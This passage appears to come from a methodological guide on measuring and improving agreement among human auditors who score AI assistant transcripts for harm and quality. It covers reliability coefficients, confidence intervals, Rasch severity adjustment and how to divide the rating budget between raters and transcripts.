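The comparison was much more certain. The AI scored higher in all 58 cases, by an average of 1.35 points (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.54). Every rater favoured the AI. When the researchers removed each rater in turn, the average advantage stayed between 1.10 and 1.60 points. The same rater scored both consultations for a patient 115 times, preferring the AI 107 times, the human 5 times and neither 3 times.

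The conclusion held because the gap was large, the researchers averaged over many cases, and a rater's severity cancelled out when that rater scored both AI and human consultations. The ICC also needs careful reading because the researchers calculated it over both groups together, so some of the agreement comes from the gap between them. The raters probably agreed less about which human audiologists were best.

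The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. It ranged from 0.64 points for one rater to 2.34 for another. The AI's advantage was 1.75 points in Chinese and 0.91 in English, but the rater with the largest gap scored only Chinese consultations. Without this rater, the Chinese figure fell to about 1.3, roughly halving the difference between the languages. The rater may have been unusually strict with the humans, or may have noticed more as a native speaker. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't separate these explanations.

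Removing raters one at a time also can't detect a problem that all of them share. The developers had used the same 21-item rubric to improve the AI, while the human audiologists never saw it. The raters' scores therefore support the claim that the AI did better on this rubric, but are weaker evidence that it gives better care.

### A rate close to a limit

Even high agreement may not settle a decision when the result is close to a limit. Suppose Ana and Ben each check the same 1,000 transcripts for breaches of the medicine rule, and the company will release the assistant only if the breach rate is at most 5%. Ana flags 40 transcripts, and Ben flags the same 40 and another 25. They agree on 97.5% of the transcripts, but Ana's breach rate of 4% is within the limit and Ben's 6.5% is above it.

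Ana and Ben agree on 97.5% of transcripts, and their kappa is 0.75. But the assistant passes by Ana's rate of 4% and fails by Ben's rate of 6.5%. Checking another 10,000 transcripts wouldn't help if Ben continued to apply the rule more strictly. If the limit were 10%, the assistant would pass by either count, so the same disagreement wouldn't affect the result.

For a claim of this kind, each auditor's rate is more informative than kappa. If all the rates fall on the same side of the limit by a comfortable margin, the team can report the result. If they fall on both sides, it should report the range and find out what the 25 disputed transcripts have in common. One clarification of the rubric might settle most of them, but the company has to choose a reading of the rule before it checks which reading would let the assistant pass.

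### Confidence intervals for a coefficient

The auditors' coefficient also depends on which transcripts they happened to score. A confidence interval shows how much it might have differed with another sample from the same assistant. The simplest general way to calculate one is the bootstrap, which resamples the transcripts the team already has.

1. Draw as many transcripts as there are in the agreement sample, at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
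2. Keep all the auditors' scores for each drawn transcript together, and calculate the coefficient.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Sort the results. The values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% are the limits of a 95% interval.

If the team used an enriched sample, it should draw the flagged and unflagged transcripts separately and apply the weights each time. If several transcripts come from the same user, it should draw users instead of transcripts, because one user's conversations tend to resemble each other.

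Ana and Ben's kappas from their two audits of 100 transcripts are less precise than they look. The interval for the kappa of 0.60 is roughly 0.44 to 0.75. The interval for the kappa of 0.22 is about 0 to 0.45, so the "fair" agreement could be anything from no better than chance to "moderate".

When the sample is small, the uncertainty in a score can span several grades. *Annual noise exposure among Malaysian young adults* gave 20 volunteers a questionnaire twice and graded the ICC on Koo and Li's bands. With 20 people and two scores each, an ICC of 0.75 has a confidence interval of about 0.47 to 0.89, which runs from "poor" to "good". In an example from AgreeStat, two raters sorted 10 items into two categories and got a coefficient of 0.50. That is "moderate" on the 1977 scale, but 10 items are too few to rule out a true value of zero.

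Hayes and Krippendorff give an example in which five people rated 40 newspaper articles on how competitive they made a political candidate seem. Ordinal alpha was 0.76, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. They estimate a 1% chance that the true alpha is below 0.70 and a 95% chance that it is below 0.80. The ratings are therefore good enough if the minimum acceptable alpha is 0.70, but almost certainly not if it is 0.80.

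Their method resamples pairs of judgments instead of whole articles. Five people who rate the same article produce ten pairs, and an article that confuses one of them will affect several pairs at once. Treating the pairs as independent makes the data seem more informative than they are, so the interval is probably too narrow. Resampling whole transcripts avoids this.

#### Compare the lower bound with the minimum

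A team should compare its minimum with the lower end of the coefficient's 95% confidence interval, not with the coefficient itself. If the true reliability is just below the minimum, the estimated coefficient will still reach the minimum about half the time, but the lower end of the interval will reach it only about 2.5% of the time.

A confidence interval that lies entirely above zero doesn't show that agreement is high enough. With several hundred transcripts, even a kappa of 0.20 can be clearly above zero. Hayes and Krippendorff call the comparison with chance irrelevant, because the useful question is whether the remaining unreliability is tolerable.

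Small studies may fail this rule even if the auditors are good. Failing it means only that the team hasn't yet shown enough agreement. If the interval includes the minimum, the team can have the auditors all score more of the same transcripts. If the whole interval is below the minimum, more transcripts probably won't help, and the team needs to improve the ratings.

Resampling transcripts also treats the auditors as fixed. With three auditors, the interval shows how much their agreement might vary with other transcripts, but not how much three other auditors would have agreed. Recalculating the result without each auditor in turn gives some idea of this, although three people are too few to represent everyone the company might hire.

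### A decision procedure

The team should complete the first three steps before it sees the agreement results.

1. **Write down the claim and the action that depends on it.** For example, the company will send any transcript with a harm score of 4 or more to a doctor, based on one auditor's score.

2. **Decide how large an error would be acceptable.** For a single score, this is a number of points. For a comparison, it is the smallest difference between the systems that would change the choice. For a rate, it is the distance from the limit. In the example, the company decides that it can accept an error of one point.

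3. **Set the minimum.** With an SD of 0.8 from an earlier pilot, the minimum ICC(2,1) for one auditor is 0.59. For a comparison or a rate, the team should instead set a limit on how far the result may change from one auditor to another.

4. **Calculate the coefficient and its interval.** Suppose the ICC(2,1) is 0.66, with an interval from 0.52 to 0.76. The team should also recalculate the SD, because the minimum changes with it.

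5. **Compare the lower end with the minimum.** Here 0.52 is below 0.59, so the team can't yet rely on one auditor's score, although the estimate of 0.66 looks sufficient. It can have the auditors score more transcripts in common to narrow the interval, or use the average of two auditors for each transcript.

6. **Repeat the conclusion with each auditor's scores alone, and then without each auditor in turn.** If system X beats system Y in every version, modest agreement needn't prevent the team from saying so. If the result reverses, the team should report that it depends on the auditor.

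7. **Report the minimum, the reason for it and the date it was set, together with the coefficient and its interval.** If the coefficient is below a common convention such as 0.667, the report should say so and show the calculation that justifies using the scores anyway.

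## Finding out why auditors disagree

If agreement is too low to support the decision, the team needs to know the cause before choosing a remedy. Training won't reconcile two auditors who both understand the rubric but want different things from the assistant, and a new rubric won't help an auditor who scores too fast.

The team should also identify which kind of agreement it lacks. Winsteps' *Rater misbehavior*, a help page for rating-analysis software, separates four aims for raters: giving identical scores, ranking in the same order, being equally lenient, and acting as independent experts. It also advises deciding how large a bias must be before it matters, and gives half a point as an example.

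### Five checks

The team should begin with each auditor's mean score on each criterion. An overall mean isn't enough, because an auditor can be strict on one criterion and lenient on another.

Next, the team should make a table for each pair of auditors, with one auditor's scores in the rows and the other's in the columns. If nearly all the disagreements lie on one side of the diagonal, one auditor is more severe. If they lie on both sides, the auditors are making slips or using different standards. The team also has to allow for how often each auditor uses each score. Jafari and colleagues studied three psychiatrists, and the strictest gave a 2 for boundaries to 96% of the answers that the most lenient gave a 4. But the strictest also gave a 2 to 89% of the other answers, so the 96% mostly reflects that psychiatrist's habit of giving 2s.

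The third check is to see where reviewers disagree. In the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* pilot, clinicians agreed 48% of the time on whether a chatbot had detected suicide risk, but only 36% of the time on whether it then acted appropriately. In *SAFE-Teen*, where three clinicians rated each conversation, alpha was 0.55, and they disagreed largely about whether a criterion applied to the conversation. A team that found this would revise the rules for when each criterion applies before changing the rating scale.

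Fourth, the team can look at the three variances behind the intraclass correlation. Here they are for the harm scores that Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev gave six transcripts.

| Source of variance | All four auditors | Without Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts (T) | 0.63 | 1.33 |
| Severity (S) | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Leftover (E) | 0.83 | 0.13 |

With all four auditors, the leftover part is the largest, so correcting for severity would achieve little. Most of the leftover part disappears when Dev is excluded, so Dev is the person for the team to talk to.

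Stanford AIMS Lab explains that repeated scores let the team divide the leftover variance into slips and what statisticians call the interaction, an auditor's stable tendency to score particular transcripts higher or lower than the others do. Suppose the four auditors score the six transcripts again, and the average squared difference between an auditor's first and second scores is 0.30. Both scores contain slips, so the variance from slips is half of that, 0.15. The remaining 0.68 of the leftover variance is interaction, which points to different standards.

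The fifth check is to interview each auditor separately about a few disputed scores, before they learn what the others gave. People can usually find a reason for a score they have already given, so the team should test each explanation on transcripts that didn't come up in the interview. If Dev says that a brisk manner is harmful, Dev's scores for the other brisk transcripts should be high too.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Remedy |
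|---|---|---|
| One auditor scores higher throughout but ranks the transcripts the same way | Severity | Retrain with anchored examples, or adjust the scores |
| Auditors differ mainly on one criterion or topic | A missing or ambiguous rule | Rewrite the rule and have auditors score that criterion again |
| An auditor's own repeat scores differ widely | Slips | Retrain, slow the pace, or average more auditors |
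| An auditor dissents in the same way twice and can state the rule behind it | A different standard | Choose a standard, or report the results under both |

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari and colleagues applied most of these checks. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 invented prompts, which varied in how severe the user's symptoms were and how directly the user described them. After their 90-minute calibration session, the three psychiatrists scored the answers without knowing which model wrote each one, and then gave interviews of 45 to 60 minutes.

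| Criterion | ICC(2,1) | Psychiatrist A's mean | Psychiatrist B's mean | Psychiatrist C's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
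| Actionability | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Even the average of all three psychiatrists had a reliability of only 0.223 to 0.556, depending on the criterion.

According to the abstract, answers about suicide and self-harm divided the psychiatrists more than any other category. The detailed results differ slightly, with an average distance from the panel's mean of 0.602 points for answers about hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.564 for delusions. The lowest average was 0.461, for attention-deficit disorder (ADHD). The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD was statistically significant (p = 0.022), but this is weak evidence because the two topics were near the extremes of a list of ten. The individual answers are better evidence for the abstract's claim. Seven of the ten most disputed concerned suicide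 or self-harm, although those topics made up only a fifth of the set.

#### Did the psychiatrists move in opposite directions?

Jafari and colleagues take their alpha of −0.203 for boundaries to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others "systematically scored low". Their own ICC contradicts that. The transcript variance in ICC(2,1) is the average covariance between pairs of raters, so it is positive only if the raters' scores rise and fall together on average. For boundaries it was positive, and the ICC's confidence interval was 0.051 to 0.123. The scores of one of the three pairs could still have moved in opposite directions.

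A constant gap in severity is enough to explain the negative alpha. The three means imply a severity variance of about 0.82. If alpha is the interval version, the published figures fit a transcript variance of about 0.10 and a residual variance of about 0.22. Transcripts would then account for roughly 9% of the variance, severity for 72% and everything else for 19%. Without severity, the ICC for boundaries would be about 0.3, which is still poor but no longer exceptional among the eight criteria.

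For active listening, by contrast, the psychiatrists' means were within 0.40 points of each other, so severity explains little of the disagreement. It must come mainly from slips or differences in standards. The study can't separate the two because nobody scored the same answer twice.

#### Which way do the harm scales run?

In the rubric, a 5 for severity of harm means "no foreseeable harm" and a 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely. The likelihood scale runs the same way. But Jafari and colleagues interpret higher scores as more harm. Psychiatrist C gave the highest harm scores and the lowest scores for empathy and boundaries, and they conclude that C had a coherent outlook, seeing the answers as both more dangerous and less adequate than the others did.

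The rubric's direction is much more plausible. The psychiatrists had its descriptions on screen as they scored, and if a 5 meant grave harm, all three would have judged the typical answer dangerous while also rating it largely correct. On the rubric's scale, C rated the answers higher on safety than the other two psychiatrists did, but lower on empathy and boundaries. That view is reasonable, but it differs from the one the paper describes.

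### Is the disagreement principled?

In the interviews, psychiatrist A's first question about any answer was whether it could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and feared that a safe but cold answer would drive people away. C stressed cultural context and said that a chatbot has no information about the user's circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed because they have different clinical philosophies, which more calibration or discussion could not reconcile.

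Boundaries is their best example, because C could state the rule about explicit disclaimers that led to the low scores. But the rubric also contributed to the disagreement. It reserved a 4 for answers with a "clear role statement" and a referral when one was warranted, and described a 2 as having no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment. An answer that suggested a doctor, offered no diagnosis and never mentioned being an AI fits neither description. A and C resolved that gap in opposite ways, and C's reading is arguably closer to the text. Checking whether the 28 answers that C did not give a 2 were the ones with an explicit statement would test C's explanation directly.

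The evidence for the other criteria is weaker. B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90, compared with 0.40 for A and 0.05 for C, so B may have scored a general impression instead of two separate qualities. That would be a difference in how people use a rubric, which training can sometimes change. The study also had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so it can't distinguish an outlook from a personal habit. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge the small panel and the lack of repeat scores, and call for replication with other experts.

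A serious argument against longer calibration is that experts who talk for long enough may agree only because they have conformed. Agreement without discussion would answer this argument, and *Beyond the Flag* (2026) reports an example. Three psychiatrists applied one written rubric to 20 posts by people who might be at risk of suicide. They didn't see each other's labels and held no consensus round, yet their weighted kappas were 0.94 to 0.96. But 20 posts is a small sample, and grading the risk in a user's post is probably easier than grading the quality of a chatbot's reply.

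Studies of replies give mixed results. The trained clinicians in the study by Bentley and colleagues reached an alpha of 0.77 (interval 0.71 to 0.82), but those in *SAFE-Teen* reached only 0.55 after two calibration sessions. The *SAFE-Teen* clinicians struggled to agree on how to balance asking about risk against raising worries that the teenager hadn't mentioned. Some disagreement among clinicians evidently remains after training, but we can't tell how much from three psychiatrists and one session.

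### Estimating severity with a many-facet Rasch model

Subtracting a point from each of Carla's scores works when everyone has scored the same transcripts. In a large audit, each auditor usually scores a different set, and a high mean could come from a severe auditor or from a bad batch. A many-facet Rasch model estimates the auditors' severity and the transcripts' harmfulness together. For a yes-or-no verdict, it is:

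log-odds of "yes" = harmfulness of the transcript + severity of the auditor

The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of "yes" divided by the chance of "no", measured in logits. Suppose Ana's severity is 0 and Carla's is 1. On a transcript with a harmfulness of 0, Ana says "yes" 50% of the time and Carla 73%. On a milder one, at −2, Ana says "yes" 12% of the time and Carla 27%. The gap between them is always one logit, but it shrinks from 23 percentage points to 15 because percentages can't go below 0 or above 100.

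For graded scores, the model applies the same idea to each step up the scale:

log(chance of score k / chance of score k − 1) = harmfulness + severity − difficulty of the criterion − threshold for step k

The difficulty is higher for criteria on which auditors seldom give high scores. The threshold shows how much harmfulness it takes to move up to score k.

Published papers usually subtract severity, so when a high score means more harm, a "severe" rater in those papers tends to report less harm, which is the opposite of what the word means here.

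The model needs overlap between auditors. If Ana scores transcripts 1 to 50, Carla scores 51 to 100, and Carla's scores are lower, no calculation can show whether she is stricter or her transcripts were worse. Ana and Carla don't have to score the same transcripts if Ben scores some from each set, because his scores link the two. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) suggests three to five ratings per item and warns that even this isn't enough if separate groups of raters never score the same material.

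#### What the model can diagnose

In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues applied the model to 100 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Five raters answered "no", "unsure" or "yes" to six questions about safety. The ICC averaged 0.24 across the questions, which indicates poor agreement but not its cause.

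The raters' severity spanned 2.49 logits, a 12-fold difference in the odds of giving the more harmful of two adjacent answers. If the rater quickest to report harm was equally likely to give either answer, the slowest would give the more harmful one only 8% of the time. The model also produces a fit statistic, which is about 1 if a rater's scores vary as much as the model predicts and higher if they are more erratic. One version was between 0.89 and 1.16 for these raters, so each seemed to apply their own standard consistently. "Unsure" was not the most likely answer at any level of harm, so the team could drop it or define it better.

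Niu and colleagues suggest that the differences in severity are legitimate differences of opinion. The fit statistics can't establish that, because a careless rater who answers "no" to nearly everything is also consistent, and the rater most reluctant to report harm did give scores close to zero throughout. The model also assumes that the six questions form a single scale, but they didn't, which makes any adjusted total doubtful.

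Splitting the variance gives the total size of the interaction, but a Rasch analysis can identify which auditors and transcripts are involved. *Using Multifacet Rasch Analysis to Examine the Effectiveness of Rater Training* recommends this analysis for people who grade aircrews, because a trainer can then ask raters about the specific crews they scored unexpectedly.

The model can also reveal a faulty scale that agreement figures miss. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) had nine language models rate social media comments for signs of hate speech. Alpha for the question about violence was 0.758, yet the thresholds between its five answers were out of order, so some answers were never the most likely choice. Sachdeva and Boudol argue that a poor fit is information about the questions or the raters, not a reason to pick a more flexible model.

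#### When to adjust the scores

Adjusting for severity matters most when different auditors score different transcripts. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analyzed 6,312 ratings of news summaries from 19 sources, most of them language models. After they adjusted for severity, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of every other source, including human writers.

The researchers call this a proof of concept, and there are two reasons to treat the new order with caution. Most raters scored all 19 versions of an article, so any consistent harshness or leniency should largely have cancelled out already. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each source, so the 19 sets of scores may not share a zero point.

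A single severity figure per auditor can also be too simple. Psychiatrist C was the strictest of the three on empathy but the most lenient on harm, so an overall correction would have made one of those scores worse. An auditor's severity can also vary along a single scale, and *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings* reports that such differences changed who passed and who failed. No adjustment can show which auditor has the right level of severity. The software usually sets zero at the average auditor's severity, which may be too lenient for the company's rule.

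### Differences between demographic groups

The conversations that Niu and colleagues analysed come from a larger collection. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States to rate 350 conversations for safety. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 each rated every conversation, giving 36,400 overall safety ratings.

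Asian raters judged 39.1% of the conversations unsafe, white raters 28.7%, and the remaining groups combined 33.9%. In a Rasch-type model that also accounts for topic, gender and individual severity, the gap between white and Asian raters was 1.05 logits (95% confidence interval about 0.13 to 1.97). Differences by age and gender were small and not statistically significant. The racial differences seemed to vary with the topic, but only one of the three reported interactions was significant, and it concerned a miscellaneous category.

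The gap between white and Asian raters is large enough to change an audit's result, but the estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 25 white and 21 Asian raters. The gap is also a poor guide to how any individual rates. The five raters in the analysis by Niu and colleagues differed by up to 2.49 logits, more than twice the gap between the two groups' averages, although the two statistical models aren't strictly comparable.

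Among simulated panels drawn from the 104 raters, the more diverse ones were more reliable, but they also tended to be larger, so diversity may contribute less to reliability than the correlation suggests. The better reason for a diverse panel is that a uniform one could agree closely on a standard that many users don't share.

*Nuanced Safety in Generative AI* (2025) argues that a choice between "safe" and "unsafe" is too coarse to capture how people differ, and favours graded ratings. With either kind of rating, a difference between groups doesn't show which group is right or whether everyone rated carefully. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet distinguish sincere differences of belief from the effects of mistakes and badly designed questions.

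Labels also differed with expertise. Google's safety experts disagreed with the majority of the 104 raters on 34% of the conversations. In most of these cases (30% of all conversations), the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe".

### Keeping the disagreement and still deciding

Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging is a policy choice, even though it looks like arithmetic. The mean of two incompatible standards may be one nobody holds, and people who later use the label can't see that reviewers disagreed. The choice also affects some users differently from others. Strict disclaimers may discourage people from relying on a chatbot too much, but may also drive away people who have little other support.

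They therefore recommend checking reliability for each criterion before combining any scores. Where reliability is poor, experts should state their standard before they start scoring, and the team should keep scores made under different standards separate. They also propose sending an answer for human review when the experts disagree about it. This works if disagreement is concentrated in a few answers, but on the boundaries criterion it would have sent almost every answer for review, because C gave nearly all of them a 2.

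A company has to decide whether to release an assistant, and keeping every score doesn't give it a single pass-or-fail answer. Aroyo and colleagues concede that they haven't worked out how to turn their raters' disagreements into safety decisions.

Both sides have a point, so a team can work out the decision under each standard. Suppose an answer needs a boundaries score of at least 3 to pass. Every answer would pass under Psychiatrist A's scores, which were all between 3 and 5, but at least 92% would fail under C's. The average over all answers and psychiatrists is 3.16, just above the pass mark, so a company that looked only at the average would have chosen the more permissive standard without noticing.

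If the assistant passes or fails under both standards, the company can act without settling the dispute. If the results differ, whoever sets the company's policy has to decide whether an answer must say that it comes from an AI. The auditors can then apply that decision, and the report can also give the result under the rejected standard.

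## Choosing how many auditors and how many transcripts

If one auditor's scores are too unreliable, the team can average the scores of several auditors who share a standard. But each extra score on a transcript uses money that could have paid for scoring another transcript. The best balance between more scores per transcript and more transcripts depends on what the company wants to claim.

### The Spearman–Brown formula

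In 1910, Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published a formula that predicts the reliability of an average from the reliability of a single score. As in the intraclass correlation, T is the variance from real differences between transcripts. Let V be all the other variance in one auditor's score (S + E). The reliability of one auditor is

r = T / (T + V)

Averaging k auditors' scores leaves T unchanged but divides V by k, so the reliability of the average, R, is

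R = T / (T + V/k) = kT / (kT + V)

Dividing the top and bottom by T + V turns T into r and V into 1 − r:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Solving for k gives the number of auditors needed for a chosen R, rounded up:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

Suppose one auditor's reliability on the harm scale is 0.269. Three auditors give (3 × 0.269) / (1 + 2 × 0.269) = 0.525. A reliability of 0.75 takes 8.2 auditors, so the team needs nine, and 0.80 takes eleven. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the 95% margins are:

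| Auditors | Reliability of the average | Margin for one transcript's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | ±1.34 |
| 3 | 0.52 | ±0.77 |
| 5 | 0.65 | ±0.60 |
| 9 | 0.77 | ±0.45 |
| 11 | 0.80 | ±0.40 |
| 20 | 0.88 | ±0.30 |

Each extra auditor helps less than the one before, and halving the margin takes four times as many people.

#### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the auditors' errors are independent, that any new auditors are as good as the first ones, and that the transcripts vary as much as those in the reliability study. If the auditors copy each other or share a prejudice, their common error counts as part of T, and adding auditors won't reduce that error.

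The assumption about transcripts can greatly change the answer. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026), diabetes specialists rated 288 answers to patients' questions, half from a chatbot and half from clinicians. Single-rater reliability for overall quality was 0.272, and the reliability of three raters' average was 0.529, as the formula predicts. But single-rater reliability was only 0.154 within the chatbot's answers and 0.045 within the clinicians'. Part of the agreement across all 288 answers came from the gap between the two groups, since the chatbot scored 0.78 points higher on average.

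By the formula, a panel needs nine raters to reach a reliability of 0.75 on the mixed set, 17 on the chatbot's answers alone and 64 on the clinicians' alone. These numbers are rough because they come from imprecise estimates. Still, a team that wants to find a chatbot's worst answers shouldn't choose its panel size from a study that mixed the chatbot's answers with clinicians' answers.

#### Extra auditors don't settle a dispute about standards

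Suppose 60% of the available auditors think brisk advice about a vitamin breaks the medicine rule, 40% think it doesn't, and nobody makes careless mistakes. A majority of three randomly chosen auditors will say it breaks the rule 65% of the time. With eleven auditors this rises to 75%, and with several hundred it is close to 100%. A larger panel identifies the majority view more reliably, but 40% of auditors still disagree with it, and the company still has to decide what the rule means.

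Averaging scores from more auditors doesn't fix an unclear rubric. Jafari and colleagues found a single-psychiatrist reliability of 0.087 for boundaries, so by the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching 0.80 would take 42 psychiatrists. Their average would still mix strict and lenient standards, and clarifying the rubric would be far cheaper.

### More transcripts or more auditors per transcript

Suppose the team can collect 600 harm scores from six auditors to estimate the assistant's average score. As in the earlier example, the auditors' severity has a standard deviation of 0.30 points and the leftover errors have one of 0.61. The transcripts' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.41.

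| Auditors per transcript | Transcripts | Reliability of one transcript's score | Margin for the assistant's average, without severity | Margin with severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 0.27 | ±0.06 | ±0.25 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.52 | ±0.08 | ±0.25 |
| 6 | 100 | 0.69 | ±0.09 | ±0.26 |

The last plan is clearly best for a verdict on a single transcript. The first plan is slightly better for estimating the assistant's average, because 600 transcripts represent the assistant better than 100 do and the slips average out either way. But severity accounts for most of the margin in every plan, since the same six people supply all the scores. If 24 auditors scored 25 transcripts each, the margin would fall to ±0.13 with the same total number of scores. The number of auditors in the whole audit can therefore matter more than the number on each transcript.

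A comparison of two assistants needs a slightly different calculation. If the same auditors score both assistants' answers to the same questions, general severity cancels out, but an auditor may still favour one assistant's style. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the error variance of each system's average as

A/n + B/m + C/(nm)

where n is the number of questions, m is the number of auditors who score all of them, A reflects how much the systems' relative performance varies between questions, B reflects auditors' preferences for particular systems, and C is everything else. Suppose A is 0.30, B is 0.01 and C is 0.50, and the team can buy 600 scores per assistant. With one auditor and 600 questions, the difference between the assistants is uncertain by ±0.30 points. With five auditors and 120 questions it is ±0.20, and with 30 auditors and 20 questions it is ±0.35. Even a small preference makes it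 risky to rely on one person.

#### The case for one rating per item

*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) seems to contradict this. It considers two classifiers, programs that sort items into two categories, and proves that with a large enough labelling budget, the best way to find the more accurate one is to collect one label per item. Dorner and Hardt also checked nearly five billion combinations of smaller budgets, accuracies and error rates, and found no exception.

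Their reasoning is easiest to follow with three labels per item. If each label is right with probability q, a majority of three is right more often, which widens the expected gap between the two classifiers' measured accuracies by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q). This factor is 1.32 for labels that are 80% accurate and never exceeds 1.5. Spending the same money on single labels for three times as many items improves precision by a factor of √3, or about 1.73.

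But the proof assumes that a new, randomly chosen person supplies each label, so no single auditor's taste can affect the whole result. Dorner and Hardt also exclude cases where errors systematically favour the worse classifier or where items are expensive to obtain. Items could easily be expensive in an audit of agents that each run for hours.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports the same choice when the goal is to rank systems. Under a fixed budget, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

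#### When the spread of opinion matters

One rating per transcript can't show how divided people are. If half of the ratings are "harmful", everyone may object to the same half of the transcripts, or half of the people may object to every transcript. Three ratings per transcript don't help much. If 30% of people would object to a transcript, a panel of three will contain no objectors 34% of the time. Even with 20 people, the estimated share who object has a margin of error of about ±20 percentage points.

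Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied the trade-off by simulation in *Forest vs Tree*. They took several datasets with many human ratings per item, fitted a statistical model to each, and used these models to generate new ratings. They compared two invented AI models, one that answered as the human raters did and one whose answers were partly noise. For each budget of ratings, they checked whether a statistical test could tell the two AI models apart at p < 0.05, meaning that two equally good models would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time.

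The table gives the smallest budget that succeeded when the worse model's answers were 30% noise, and the number of ratings per item that worked best at that budget.

| Dataset | Match with the majority verdict | Match with the spread of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (social media comments) | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| DICES (chatbot conversations) | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
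| D3code (offensive text) | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |
| Jobs, five possible answers | 250 ratings, 1 per item | 250 ratings, 40 per item |
| Jobs, twelve possible answers | 500 ratings, 100 per item | 250 ratings, 240 per item |

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that more items help with majority verdicts and more raters help capture the range of opinion. They say the usual one to five raters are often too few. But in their simulations, one rater was usually best for majority verdicts, so the popular choice of three to five may suit neither purpose.

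An audit team shouldn't copy the numbers in the last column. A budget of 500 with 80 ratings per item covers only about six conversations, which are too few to represent an assistant's behavior and unlikely to include a rare violation. The simulated models also gave each item as many answers as it had human ratings, so part of the benefit of adding raters came from the extra model answers. The budget needed also depends on the dataset and the measure. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), which used a similar method, the smallest sufficient budget ranged from 200 to 20,000 ratings.

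### Keeping each auditor's ratings together

The simulations in *Forest vs Tree* treated every rating as if it came from a different person. In practice, one harsh auditor may score dozens of transcripts, so those scores are not independent.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters on three of the same datasets, but resampled the real ratings instead of generating new ones. In DICES, every rater scored every conversation. In Toxicity, the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch, and 17,280 people rated 107,620 comments in total. D3code has 4,554 items and 4,309 raters from 21 countries.

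The simpler resampling method draws items at random and then draws raters separately for each item. A harsh rater drawn for one item may not be drawn for the next, so harshness averages out more than it should. For DICES, the researchers compared this method with one that draws conversations and raters, then keeps each drawn rater's scores for all the drawn conversations. For Toxicity, they drew batches, then comments and raters within each batch. They used only the simpler method for D3code.

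Ignoring who gave each rating made the p-values too small. On DICES, with 5,000 ratings and a worse model whose answers were 30% noise, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the analysis ignored raters and 0.045 when it kept each rater's ratings together. With 20% noise, the analysis that ignored raters needed 25,000 ratings to find a significant difference, while the one that grouped ratings by rater found none even with 50,000.

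On Toxicity with 30% noise, the simpler method needed 500 ratings to show a significant difference in accuracy, and the batch method needed 2,500. With 20% noise, they needed 1,000 and 5,000. The exact ratio is uncertain because the experiments covered only certain budgets. At 30% noise, 250 ratings were too few for the simpler method and 1,000 were too few for the batch method, so the batch method could need anywhere from about two to ten times as many ratings.

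A similar calculation for the health assistant shows why the increase can be so large. Differences in how severely auditors score account for about 14% of the variance in their harm scores. Twenty scores from one auditor therefore estimate the assistant's average about as precisely as 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.14) = 5.5 scores that each come from a different auditor.

The results also weaken the rule that majority verdicts need only one rating per item. One rating was still best for Toxicity, but the best number was 40 for DICES and 100 for D3code, even with the simpler method. These are simulations on three datasets with randomly added errors, and Pandita and colleagues haven't tested their budgets by collecting new ratings. The warning about p-values is more dependable than any particular budget. A team testing a difference between two assistants should resample auditors as well as transcripts,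 or use a statistical model that includes both.

### Who scores which transcripts

Suppose six auditors are available for 100 transcripts. All six could score every transcript. Alternatively, the team could assign three auditors to each transcript. It could rotate through all 20 possible groups of three, giving each group five transcripts, or split the auditors into two fixed groups and give each group 50.

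| | Everyone rates everything | Overlapping subsets | Separate batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total scores | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| Scores per auditor | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Transcripts that each pair shares | 100 | 20 | 50 within a group, 0 between groups |
| Agreement between pairs | Every pair, most precisely | Every pair, less precisely | Only within groups |
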